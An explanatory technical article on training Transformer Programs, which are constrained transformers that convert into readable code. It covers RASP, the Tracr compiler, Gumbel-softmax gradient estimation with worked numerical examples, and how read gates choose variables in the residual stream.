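# Training transformers by gradient descent so that they convert into discrete programs

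## What a Transformer Program is and why its training is a discrete search

A Transformer Program is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, constrained so that an automatic procedure can convert the trained network into ordinary Python code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) proposed this as an alternative to reverse-engineering. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a trained network runs usually inspect its weights and activations by hand, which is laborious and yields only a partial description. With a Transformer Program, they can open the code in a debugger and follow an input through it line by line. The constraints make training harder because every part of the network must end up with one option from a finite list, such as which variable to read or which value to match. Gradient descent, the standard training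 method for neural networks, instead makes small adjustments to real numbers.

### The parts of an ordinary transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In everyday language models these are words or pieces of words, and in the small tasks used in this literature they are single letters, digits or brackets. The network starts with a vector for each token, called an embedding, which encodes both the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its result to what the vector already holds. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, computes a result, and writes that result back through another matrix.

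Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has one or more heads, and a head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head writes the weighted average of the values to position i. Roughly, the query describes the kind of position to fetch from, the key describes what kind of position j is, and the value is the information fetched. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, do the rest of the computation at each position separately.

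Ordinary training does not reserve separate coordinates in the residual stream for each piece of information. Different heads may write to the same subspace, which Friedman and colleagues give as a reason it is hard to trace what one component passes to another. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, produced such overlap on purpose. They began with a small transformer that computed, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that were the letter x. Its 14-dimensional stream kept every variable separate. They then froze its weights and trained a single matrix to compress the stream into fewer dimensions. Six dimensions were enough for essentially the original performance. In a version with eight, the variables that mattered most for the answer mostly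 kept their own dimensions, the irrelevant token variables disappeared, and the position variables ended up in directions that were no longer at right angles. Lindner and colleagues could read the compressed stream only because they knew which variables had gone into it, which nobody knows for a transformer that comes straight out of training.

### RASP and Tracr: from code to weights

The link between transformers and readable code comes from RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that each operation corresponds to a part of a transformer. Elementwise operations, such as adding one to every number in a sequence, correspond to feed-forward layers. The operations `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to attention.

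`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no rule called a predicate. It returns a table with a row for each query and a column for each key, and marks every pair that satisfies the rule. `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and for each row it returns the average of the values in the marked columns. To reverse the string "hey", the programmer uses each position's index (0, 1, 2) as its key, the length minus the index minus one as its query, and equality as the predicate:

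| Position | Query | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | h |

Each row has a single mark, so `aggregate` copies one letter. If a row marked the first two of the values 10, 20 and 30, `aggregate` would return their average, 15. Letters can't be averaged, so Transformer Programs let a head that copies letters pick only one position. The reversal program needs two layers because an attention head must first compute the length of the string.

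Weiss and colleagues used RASP to predict how many layers and heads a task requires, but did not derive the actual weights. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, generates these weights. It traces a RASP program into a graph of operations, works out the finite set of values each variable can take, and translates each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block. It then assigns these blocks to layers, reserves a separate subspace of the residual stream for each variable, and assembles the weight matrices. Because the resulting transformer's algorithm is known in advance, it is a good test case for interpretability tools. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still compiles RASP programs by this procedure, and describes existing collections of 121 and 86 programs.

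Compilation requires a program that a person (or, for the collection of 121, GPT-4) has already written. Writing one is manageable for sorting or counting, but Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

### From training to code

Friedman and colleagues work in the opposite direction, training a transformer on examples of a task and obtaining the program at the end. When they wrote, there was no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer into RASP. Since then, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) has extracted programs from trained transformers, but it counts an extraction as successful once the program matches the model with an accuracy above 0.9, so some disagreement remains. Friedman and colleagues avoid this approximation by restricting the transformer before training starts, so that every setting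 it can end up with corresponds to a program.

Their restrictions are of two kinds. The first keeps the residual stream disentangled, so that every named variable occupies its own block of coordinates. A categorical variable of cardinality k takes one of k values and fills k coordinates, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Each module appends its output as a new block and never overwrites an old one. An attention-only model with L layers of H heads starts with two variables (token and position) and ends with (2 + L × H) × k coordinates in the stream.

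The second kind concerns what a module may compute. An attention head reads exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and a read gate records each choice. A predicate matrix, a k-by-k table of zeros and ones, pairs each query value with one key value. Larger models add feed-forward layers small enough to write out as lookup tables, and heads that count matches. Only the final classifier, which adds up scores for the possible answers, keeps real-valued weights.

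### The benchmark tasks and two measures of accuracy

Most results on Transformer Programs concern seven small tasks that Weiss and colleagues devised to illustrate RASP. Each task requires an output at every input position.

- **Reverse:** the input backwards. "abbc" gives "cbba".
- **Histogram:** for each token, how often it occurs in the input. "abbc" gives 1, 2, 2, 1.
- **Double histogram:** for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. "abbc" gives 2, 1, 1, 2, since a and c both occur once and only b occurs twice.
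- **Sort:** the tokens in ascending order. "cbab" gives "abbc".
- **Most-frequent:** each distinct token once, the commonest first, with ties in order of first appearance. "abbc" gives "bac".
- **Dyck-1:** for each prefix of a string of round brackets, whether it is balanced (T), unbalanced but still possible to complete (P), or beyond repair (F). "()())" gives PTPTF.
- **Dyck-2:** the same with two types of bracket, where each closing bracket must match the latest open one. "({})(}" gives PPPTPF.

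In Friedman and colleagues' main experiments, inputs have at most 16 tokens for the two Dyck tasks and at most 8 for the others. Each task has 20,000 distinct examples, 16,000 for training and the rest for validation and testing.

There are two ways to score the answers. Token accuracy is the share of scored output positions that are right, while sequence accuracy is the share of examples in which every scored position is right. Suppose a program for reverse receives two strings:

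- "abc" requires "cba", and the program returns "cba": three tokens out of three.
- "abbc" requires "cbba", and the program returns "cbbc": three tokens out of four.

Its token accuracy is 6/7, or 86%, and its sequence accuracy is 50%. The gap widens as answers get longer. If errors at different positions were independent, a program with 90% token accuracy would get an entire eight-token answer right only 43% of the time.

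Weiss and colleagues measured token accuracy, and Friedman and colleagues followed them. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) report both token accuracy and sequence accuracy, which can differ widely. On a further task, adding two numbers of up to two digits, their selected baseline reached a token accuracy of 75.12% and a sequence accuracy of 2.73%. In the most-frequent task, the answer can be shorter than the input. The scoring code that Lee and colleagues inherited also counts the filler symbols after the answer, which can raise token accuracy wherever the filler is easy to predict.

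### How many programs a small model contains

As a first illustration, Friedman and colleagues used a task simpler than any of the seven. The input alternates letters and digits and ends with a letter, and the model must output the digit that followed that letter earlier in the string. For example, a1b2b2a gives 1. If the final letter is new, as in d2c1a2b, the correct output is a special "unknown" token. The model has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward layers, and each head can attend only to earlier positions. All its variables have cardinality 10, so its stream ends with 40 coordinates.

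Friedman and colleagues trained five such models from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest test loss. It made no errors on held-out data, and its code shows a two-step method. The first head copies the preceding token to each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| First head's output | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

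The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. The query at position 7 is "a". Position 2 is the only earlier position with an "a" in the bottom row, so the head copies the token there, which is 1.

The two heads in this program could be set in about 2 × 10²² ways, which is the product of the number of options for each head. The first head's query, key and value can each read either of two variables, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Its predicate matrix assigns one of ten key values to each of ten query values, so there are 10¹⁰ possible matrices. The second head can also read the first head's output, which gives it 3³ = 27 combinations, and it has another 10¹⁰ possible matrices.

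A computer that tested a billion settings per second would need roughly 680,000 years to go through them all, and fitting a classifier's weights for each setting would add to that time. Many of the settings are equivalent. In the program that Friedman and colleagues print, the first head fetches from position 0 when it is at position 9, where a strict copying rule would fetch from position 8. The difference is harmless because position 9 always holds a letter and the method only needs the token before each digit. Even allowing for such duplicates, there are too many settings to test, and the benchmark models are far larger. The best model for reverse has twelve copying heads with cardinality 8, and their predicate matrices alone allow 8⁹⁶, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶, combinations.

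Some methods search for programs directly, without training a network. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) synthesises programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP, with a time limit of 300 seconds. Its best training accuracy stayed below 84% for languages that C-RASP cannot express. Friedman and colleagues chose gradient descent, which can handle huge spaces of real-valued weights because it doesn't enumerate them. At each step, it computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

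A head reads either the token variable or the position variable, and this choice can't be changed slightly. The problem remains if each variable has a real-valued score and the head always reads the one with the higher score. Suppose the token variable has a score of 1.3 and the position variable a score of 0.4. Raising the second score to 0.41 doesn't change the choice, so the outputs and the loss stay the same. The derivative is therefore zero, and it stays zero until the two scores meet, where the loss can jump and the derivative does not exist. The gradient never indicates whether the position variable would have been the better one to read.

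Trying single changes and keeping those that help would also be difficult, because the choices depend on each other. Copying the preceding token and the second head's matching rule, which uses the copies as keys, each help little without the other.

Friedman and colleagues therefore train a relaxation, which replaces the discrete choices with continuous ones. They use the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the options' scores and turns the scores into weights for mixing the options. Early in training, a head can read a blend of several variables, and the blend shifts toward a single variable as training continues. The network with blended choices is the soft model. Setting each choice to its highest-scoring option gives the hard model, which a fixed procedure converts into the extracted program. Lee and colleagues test all three separately because the three may give different answers.

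## Gumbel-softmax: a random choice that gradients can pass through

Gumbel-softmax makes a random choice among several options so that a small change in any option's score slightly changes the result. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced it independently, the second under the name "Concrete distribution". Both groups wanted to train networks that make random discrete choices while processing an input, such as image models that describe each picture by a few ten-way choices. Friedman and colleagues apply it to the weights of a Transformer Program. Each read gate has a real-valued score for each variable it could read, and each row of a predicate matrix has a score for each key value it could match.

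### The Gumbel-max trick

Gumbel-softmax builds on the Gumbel-max trick, a way to choose randomly among options according to their scores. Suppose three options have scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. To pick an option with exactly these probabilities, the trick adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and takes the option with the highest sum. A computer can generate each random number by drawing u uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating g = −log(−log u).

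This works because −log u behaves like a random waiting time. Adding a separate g to each score s and picking the option with the highest sum is equivalent to giving each option an alarm clock that rings at random with rate eˢ, then picking the option whose clock rings first. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax probability.

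If the noise for the three options happens to be 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the sums are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3. The second option is chosen because its sum is the largest, even though the first has the highest score.

The trick also separates the randomness from the scores, which is called reparameterization. The noise comes from the same distribution whatever the scores are, and every step after the draw is deterministic. If those steps were all smooth, gradient descent could hold the noise fixed and calculate how each score affects the loss. But the last step is an argmax, a hard choice of the option with the highest sum, so it provides no useful gradient.

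### Replacing the argmax with a softmax

Jang and Maddison's groups both replace the argmax with a second softmax, which divides each sum by a temperature τ. The weight of option i is

yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

where sᵢ is the option's score and gᵢ its noise. With the numbers above, a temperature of 3 gives weights of about 0.36, 0.42 and 0.22. At a temperature of 0.1 the weights are about 0.02, 0.98 and 0.00, which is almost one-hot.

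The second option has the largest weight at both temperatures, because dividing all the sums by the same number does not change their order. Maddison and colleagues prove that, at any temperature, the chance that an option ends up with the largest weight equals its softmax probability. They also show that blends become rare at low temperatures. With n options and a temperature of 1/(n − 1) or lower, the probability density has no peak among the blends. For a row of a predicate matrix with cardinality 8, this threshold is about 0.14. Friedman and colleagues cross it during training by lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01.

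Lowering the temperature makes each draw closer to one-hot, but it doesn't make the draws pick the same option more often. If two options have equal scores, each wins half the draws even at a temperature of 0.01. If their scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring option wins 99.3% of the time. Training therefore has to widen the gaps between scores while the temperature falls.

### The gradient

Differentiating the formula gives the effect of score j on weight i:

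∂yᵢ/∂sⱼ = yᵢ(δᵢⱼ − yⱼ)/τ

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. An option's effect on its own weight is therefore y(1 − y)/τ. Its maximum, at y = 1/2, is 1/(4τ), which is 0.083 at a temperature of 3 and 25 at a temperature of 0.01.

To get the gradient for a score, the chain rule combines these derivatives with the slope of the loss for each weight. The result for score j is yⱼ/τ times the difference between option j's slope and the weighted average of all the slopes. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of options whose slopes are below average. Suppose the slopes in the running example are 2, 1 and 3, so that shifting weight to the second option would reduce the loss most:

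| Temperature | Weights | Gradient for each score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.36, 0.42, 0.22 | 0.024, −0.112, 0.088 |
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98, 0.00 | 0.177, −0.177, 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

At a temperature of 3, all three scores receive a useful correction. At 0.1, the draw provides almost no information about the third option. At 0.01, the noisy sums of 1.2 and 1.6 are so far apart that the largest entry of the derivative is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though the derivative's peak is at its highest. Large gradients occur only in the rare draws that nearly tie. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which uses Gumbel-softmax to alter the categorical entries of data tables, reports both problems at low temperatures, with gradients that vary more and may also vanish.

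### Bias and variance

A gradient estimate is biased if its average over many draws differs from the true gradient, and it has high variance if individual draws scatter widely around that average.

A gate with two options, A and B, makes both problems visible. Suppose their scores are equal, the loss is 1 if the gate reads A and 2 if it reads B, and the loss of a blend lies on a straight line between the two. Each option wins half the time, so the expected loss is 1.5. Its exact derivative with respect to A's score is the probability of A, times the probability of B, times the difference in loss: 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.25. Gumbel-softmax gives these estimates:

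| Temperature | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | −0.25 | 2.0 |

At the highest temperature, every draw gives nearly the same gradient estimate, but that estimate is only a third of the correct size. At the lowest temperature, the average estimate is correct, but the standard deviation is eight times the average. About 97 draws in 100 then contribute almost nothing, and the other three supply almost all of the gradient.

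A gradient estimate that is uniformly too small does little harm here, because Friedman and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size. The bias is more serious when the loss of a blend differs from the weighted average of its parts' losses, because the gradient can then point toward a blend that no program can carry out.

Errors can also build up when one relaxed choice feeds into another. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), a simulation makes random choices at each time step. As the number of steps grew, the average gradient estimate stayed close to the exact gradient at a temperature of 0.1 but moved further from it at 1.0, even though the individual estimates at 1.0 were close together. A Transformer Program with two or three layers has a much shorter chain of choices, but its later layers also read the relaxed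 outputs of earlier ones.

### Other ways to obtain a gradient

A plain softmax also turns scores into smooth weights, but without noise. At a temperature of 0.1, scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 always give the first option more than 99% of the weight. With Gumbel-softmax, the first option gets the largest weight in 51% of draws, the second in 31% and the third in 19%, so training keeps trying options that currently have lower scores. Training with a plain softmax minimizes the loss of one particular blend, while training with Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature minimizes something close to the average loss of many discrete settings, weighted by their probabilities.

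The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs no relaxation. It draws a discrete option, runs the network with it, and multiplies the resulting loss by the derivative of that option's log-probability. For the two-option gate, this derivative with respect to A's score is 0.5 if the draw is A and −0.5 if it is B. The estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for A or 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for B, and the average is exactly −0.25. The estimator is unbiased for any loss, including one that has no slope.

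Its weakness is high variance. If both losses were higher by 100, the true gradient would be the same, but the two draws would give estimates of 50.5 and −51. Subtracting a baseline from the loss helps. With the original losses and a baseline of 1.5, both draws give exactly −0.25. A good baseline is harder to find in a network with many interacting choices, where the loss from one draw is little help in identifying which choice was responsible. Gumbel-softmax uses more information, because the slope of the loss at a blend also indicates how the losing options would have affected the loss.

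The straight-through estimator lies between these approaches. It runs the network with a one-hot choice but calculates the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth set of weights. In the original version, those weights are the softmax probabilities. Jang and colleagues also propose a straight-through form of Gumbel-softmax, which uses the top option of a noisy draw in the forward calculation and differentiates the soft weights of the same draw. The network never runs on a blend of options, but the gradient is for a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the loss.

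This mismatch causes a bias. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which concerns image generation, proves that part of the bias remains as the temperature τ approaches 0, unless one option already has a probability of 1. In the two-option gate, for example, suppose that a weight of y on option A produces a loss of y³, so that the loss is 1 for A and 0 for B. The exact derivative with respect to A's score is 0.25, and the soft version of Gumbel-softmax approaches it as the temperature falls. The straight-through version approaches 0.375 because it measures the slope only at the two ends of the curve, where it is 3 and 0. Those average to 1.5, while the average slope over the whole curve is 1.

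Friedman and colleagues used the software library PyTorch, whose function `torch.nn.functional.gumbel_softmax` supports both forms. According to its documentation, the function returns soft weights by default, and its `hard` setting makes it return one-hot choices that it differentiates as if they were soft. The loss in *Learning Transformer Programs* uses soft samples.

Jang and colleagues compared the estimators on small images of handwritten digits, using networks with 20 random variables of ten values each. In one task the network predicted the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and in the other it learned to generate whole digits. They trained the soft version on blends but tested it with one-hot choices. The numbers are test losses, so lower is better:

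| Estimator | Lower half of a digit | Whole digits |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp (score function with a baseline from a linear approximation of the loss) | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |

The soft version did best on both tasks. Jang and colleagues write that the straight-through version also beat the older estimators on categorical variables, but MuProp's loss was slightly lower on whole digits. Maddison and colleagues, however, found that their relaxation sometimes beat VIMCO, a strong score-function estimator, and sometimes lost to it. They preferred the relaxation partly because it needs no special treatment in standard software.

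### The loss over whole programs

When there are few options, none of these estimators is necessary, because the training code can run the network once for each option and weight the losses by the options' probabilities. Maddison and colleagues say this is always the better choice when it is computationally feasible. In *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026), a reinforcement learning system picks among several component policies, and summing over them removes the need for a score-function estimate of that choice.

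A Transformer Program has too many combinations for this. The small two-layer model in the letter-and-digit task has about 2 × 10²² settings. Each of its two heads has three read gates and ten predicate rows, so a setting consists of only 26 discrete choices. The options for these choices have 215 real-valued scores, 15 for the gates and 200 for the predicate rows, which together assign a probability to every setting.

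Friedman and colleagues write Φ for all the scores and θ for one complete set of discrete weights. The probability of θ, written p(θ | Φ), is the product of the probabilities of its individual choices. Training minimizes

L(Φ) = E over θ from p(θ | Φ) of [ E over (w, y) from the data of [ −log p(y | w; θ) ] ]

The inner part is the usual training loss, which is small when the network with weights θ gives a high probability to the correct answer y for an input w. The inner E averages this over the data, and the outer E averages over programs. The loss is therefore low when programs drawn at random from the current distribution usually do well. Training adjusts the real-valued weights of the final classifier at the same time.

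Because the distribution has a product form, it cannot link one choice to another. Suppose two gates must either both read the token variable or both read the position variable, and all four scores are equal. The two gates then disagree in half of all draws. The exact gradient is also zero, because as long as the second gate chooses evenly, changing the first gate's probabilities leaves the rate of agreement at one half. The gradient can reinforce one of the two solutions only after a chance change in the scores has favored it.

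Even when each choice is nearly settled, many choices together can still leave a lot of randomness. If each of the 26 choices had a 99% chance of taking its top option, all 26 would do so in only 77% of draws. For the 96 predicate rows in the copying heads of the best reverse model, the figure would be 38%, although many of those rows may not affect the answer.

### One draw for a whole batch

Friedman and colleagues estimate the outer average by drawing S sets of weights at each training step, with S set to 1. They draw the weights with Gumbel-softmax, so θ is a set of blends rather than a discrete program until the temperature is low. In the benchmark runs, each step uses a batch of 512 of the 16,000 training examples, and a run goes through the data 250 times, which comes to roughly 8,000 draws per run.

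The order of the two averages matters. In the image models of Jang and colleagues, the noise falls on activations, the values the network calculates for a particular input. Each image has its own draw, so a larger batch averages over more draws. In Friedman and colleagues' estimate, the noise falls on the weights, and all 512 examples share one draw. An unlucky draw can therefore make a head read the position variable instead of the token variable for the entire batch.

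The variance of the gradient at one step then has two parts:

variance = (variance caused by the weight draw) + (variance between examples)/B

where B is the batch size. Suppose both variances are 4. With 512 examples, the total is 4 + 4/512, or about 4.008, and doubling the batch only lowers it to 4.004. If each example had its own draw, both parts would shrink with the batch, and the total would be 8/512, or about 0.016.

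Separate draws would estimate the same loss, since the order of averaging over programs and examples doesn't matter, but the network would have to handle 512 different sets of weights at once. Another remedy is to raise S, which divides the first part by S but requires S runs of the network per step. Adam also keeps a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out some of the step-to-step noise.

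Categorical attention has to pick one position to copy from, and Friedman and colleagues also relax this choice with Gumbel-softmax during training. The choice depends on the input, so each query position in each example has its own noise instead of sharing it. A larger batch does average out this noise.

Recent research on these estimators has tried to reduce their variance without adding much bias. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured the standard deviation of several gradient estimators over 1,024 samples, using a fixed data batch so that only the random choices varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 for the straight-through method and 7.4 for ReinMax, which corrects some of the straight-through method's bias. Replacing the random choice in one part of ReinMax with the top-scoring option lowered its standard deviation to 2.9, but the added bias made the method useless in practice.

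Wang and Bui's estimators borrow from an earlier method called Gumbel-Rao, which averages the soft gradient over many sets of noise that would all have led to the same one-hot choice. In theory, this lowers the variance of the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimate without changing its average. The network still runs only once, but the method is about three times slower overall. Wang and Bui combined this averaging with ReinMax and got better results than with ReinMax alone on image models with discrete variables.

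Their experiments put the noise on activations, so the gain may not carry over to Transformer Programs. Gumbel-Rao needs only one run of the network because all its noise draws lead to the same one-hot choice. With the soft samples that Friedman and colleagues use, each draw produces different weights and needs its own run. After a switch to the straight-through form, the averaging would take little computation, but the one-hot choice would still be random and shared by the whole batch.

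## How each module chooses the variables it reads

A read gate selects the variable that a module reads from the residual stream. It can select one variable without picking up others because the stream is disentangled, with each variable in its own block of coordinates. During training the gates are soft, so a module reads several variables at once and writes the mixture back into the stream.

### Blocks and read gates

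Suppose the stream holds m categorical variables, each with cardinality k. At every position, the stream is then a row of m × k numbers, x = [x₁, …, x_m], where the block xᵢ is the one-hot vector of variable i. A read gate π has one entry per variable. In the finished program, one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Friedman and colleagues turn the gate into a projection matrix by stacking m copies of the k-by-k identity matrix I, each multiplied by its gate entry:

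W = [π₁I; …; π_mI]ᵀ

Multiplying the stream by this matrix gives

xW = π₁x₁ + π₂x₂ + … + π_mx_m

With a one-hot gate, every term but one is zero, so the module receives an exact copy of one block. For example, with a cardinality of 4, the letters a to d and the positions are each numbered 0 to 3. If the letter b is at position 2, the token block is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the position block is (0, 0, 1, 0). The gate (1, 0) returns the token block and the gate (0, 1) returns the position block. An ordinary transformer could set each of the 32 entries of the matrix W to any real number, but the constraint leaves only two possible matrices.

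Each attention head has three gates, one each for its query, key and value. A feed-forward layer has one gate per input, and Friedman and colleagues give each layer two inputs.

### Fixed slots for writing

Each module appends its output to the stream as a new block, so modules don't choose where to write, and a head only learns what to copy. This is equivalent to starting with a wider stream whose later blocks are zero and having each module fill the block reserved for it.

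This reduces the number of discrete choices that must be learned by gradient descent, and it prevents two modules from writing to the same coordinates. It also makes the stream wider, because every categorical output adds k coordinates. Even a useless output stays in the stream, where every later gate can select it.

Each head's output slot is fixed, but the meaning of its contents depends on the head's value gate. A 1 at a given coordinate of the output block stands for a letter or digit if the gate reads the token variable, or for a position if it reads the position variable. The extraction procedure follows these gates from layer to layer to determine which type of value each variable holds, and prints letters instead of index numbers in the code where it can.

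### The gates of the letter-and-digit model

The two-layer model that outputs the digit after an earlier copy of the final letter has four blocks of ten coordinates. The ten token values are four letters, four digits, a start symbol and a padding symbol. For the input a1b2b2a, the stream at the last position ends up as follows:

| Coordinates | Variable | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Token | a |
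| 11–20 | Position | 7 |
| 21–30 | First head's output | 2 |
| 31–40 | Second head's output | 1 |

Only four of the 40 coordinates are 1. The first head can choose between two variables, so each of its projection matrices has 20 rows and 10 columns. The second head can also read the first head's output, which gives its matrices 30 rows. After training, the gates are:

| Head | Gate | Token | Position | First head's output |
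|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Query | 0 | 1 | – |
| First | Key | 0 | 1 | – |
| First | Value | 1 | 0 | – |
| Second | Query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Key | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Value | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second head compares the current token with the copies the first head writes to coordinates 21–30, so it depends on the first head's value gate. If that gate read the position variable, coordinates 21–30 would hold positions, and the second head would compare letters with position numbers.

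### Blended reads during training

Suppose that, during training, one Gumbel-softmax draw for a read gate gives the token variable a weight of 0.6 and the position variable a weight of 0.4. For the letter b at position 2, the head reads

0.6 × (0, 1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0)

The 0.4 comes from position 2, but the letter c also has index 2. Everything after the gate therefore treats the input as 60% "index 1" and 40% "index 2", with no marker of which variable each part came from. For the letter b at position 1, the result is (0, 1, 0, 0), the same as a hard gate on either variable would give.

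If this is a value gate and the head attends only to this position, the head writes the blend into its own block. The coordinates of different blocks stay separate, but this block now holds part of a letter and part of a position. Heads in the next layer may blend it again with other variables. The variables in the stream are fully separated only after the gates have hardened.

Blending affects matching too, because a head has a single predicate matrix for whatever its query and key gates read. Suppose the matrix pairs each index with the one below it. For positions, this means "look at the preceding position". For letters, it means "b matches a, c matches b". If the query and key gates both have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the score adds up four comparisons:

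- token with token, with a weight of 0.36
- token with position, with a weight of 0.24
- position with token, with a weight of 0.24
- position with position, with a weight of 0.16

The query again comes from the letter b at position 2. Its score for position 1 depends on the letter there:

| Letter at position 1 | Soft score | Score if both gates read tokens | Score if both gates read positions |
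|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, 0.24 of the score comes from comparing the query's position with the key's letter. Position 2 matches index 1, which happens to be the index of b. Numbering the letters in a different order would change the soft score but not the task.

Despite these accidental matches, the blend is useful for training because it provides a gradient for both variables. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended vector is (0, 2, −1, 0). The gradient for each gate weight is the dot product of this vector and the variable's block. That gives 2 for the token variable and −1 for the position variable, so gradient descent raises the position variable's score. An actual training run sums these gradients over every position and example in the batch.

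These slopes also depend on the current predicate matrix. If training has so far fitted a row to the letter c, the head also matches position 2 by the rule for c. The position variable can therefore look like a bad choice because the matching rule suits letters. To switch a head from tokens to positions, training has to change both the gate and the rule.

A soft gate can also carry more information than a hard one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each of the 16 combinations of letter and position produces a different vector, so later parts of the network could in principle recover both variables. A hard gate passes on only four different vectors. A soft model may learn to depend on the extra information, which is lost when the gate hardens. The noise makes that information harder to use, because it changes the weights with every batch.

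### More options in later layers

Every new block is another option for the gates above it. Friedman and colleagues' best model for reverse has three layers, each with four copying heads, four counting heads and two feed-forward layers. The copying heads and feed-forward layers each write one categorical variable, so every layer adds six:

| Layer | Categorical variables available | Gate settings per copying head | Average weight per variable at equal scores |
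|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 512 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14 | 2,744 | 7.1% |

Each head has three gates, so the number of possible gate settings is the cube of the number of variables. The number of scores grows much more slowly, from 6 per head in the first layer to 42 in the third. But when all the scores are equal, the one variable that a third-layer head needs makes up on average only a fourteenth of what the head reads, and the other thirteen are added into the same eight coordinates.

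Friedman and colleagues counted what the heads read in trained programs for the benchmark tasks, using models with three layers and eight heads per layer. For the copying heads, the shares were:

| Layer | Queries that read position | Keys that read position | Values that read an earlier module's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 54% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 58% | 54% | 75% |

The value gates show that the models learn to chain modules together. But the query and key gates mostly read the position variable, even in the third layer, where a gate that chose at random would read it only about 6% or 7% of the time. Some preference for position makes sense, because tasks such as reverse and sort depend on it. Position may also be easier to learn to use, since its block is one-hot from the first training step, while the outputs of earlier heads are still blends. The counts alone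 cannot distinguish these explanations. Friedman and colleagues conclude that attention is the harder part to train, based on an experiment in which they set some gates and matching rules by hand.

### Several values per word

In the small tasks, each token has its own value and a fixed one-hot vector. This is impractical with a large vocabulary. For their language tasks, Friedman and colleagues keep the 10,000 most common words and replace all others with an "unknown" token, but a single variable with 10,000 values would still require a predicate matrix with 100 million entries for every head that compares words.

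They instead use a factored categorical embedding, which describes each word by several learned categorical variables. Their best model for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, organizations and places in text, uses four variables with 32 values each. Each word takes up 128 coordinates, and a predicate matrix has only 1,024 entries. The four variables can take 32⁴, or about a million, combinations of values, more than enough to give each of the 10,000 words its own.

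Two words can still have the same combination of values. In a program that sorts questions by topic, "when" and "date" have the same value for all four variables, so the program cannot distinguish them. A gate can read only one of the four variables, and a single variable is less precise than the combination. Each variable has 32 values for 10,000 words, so a value covers about 312 words on average.

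Some of the learned groups are easy to interpret. In the named entity program, one value of the fourth variable includes "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England". Another includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". One head copies the fourth variable from the preceding word, and the classifier raises the score for a place name if the copied value is the one that includes "at" and "In". Other groups are harder to interpret, such as one that includes "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper".

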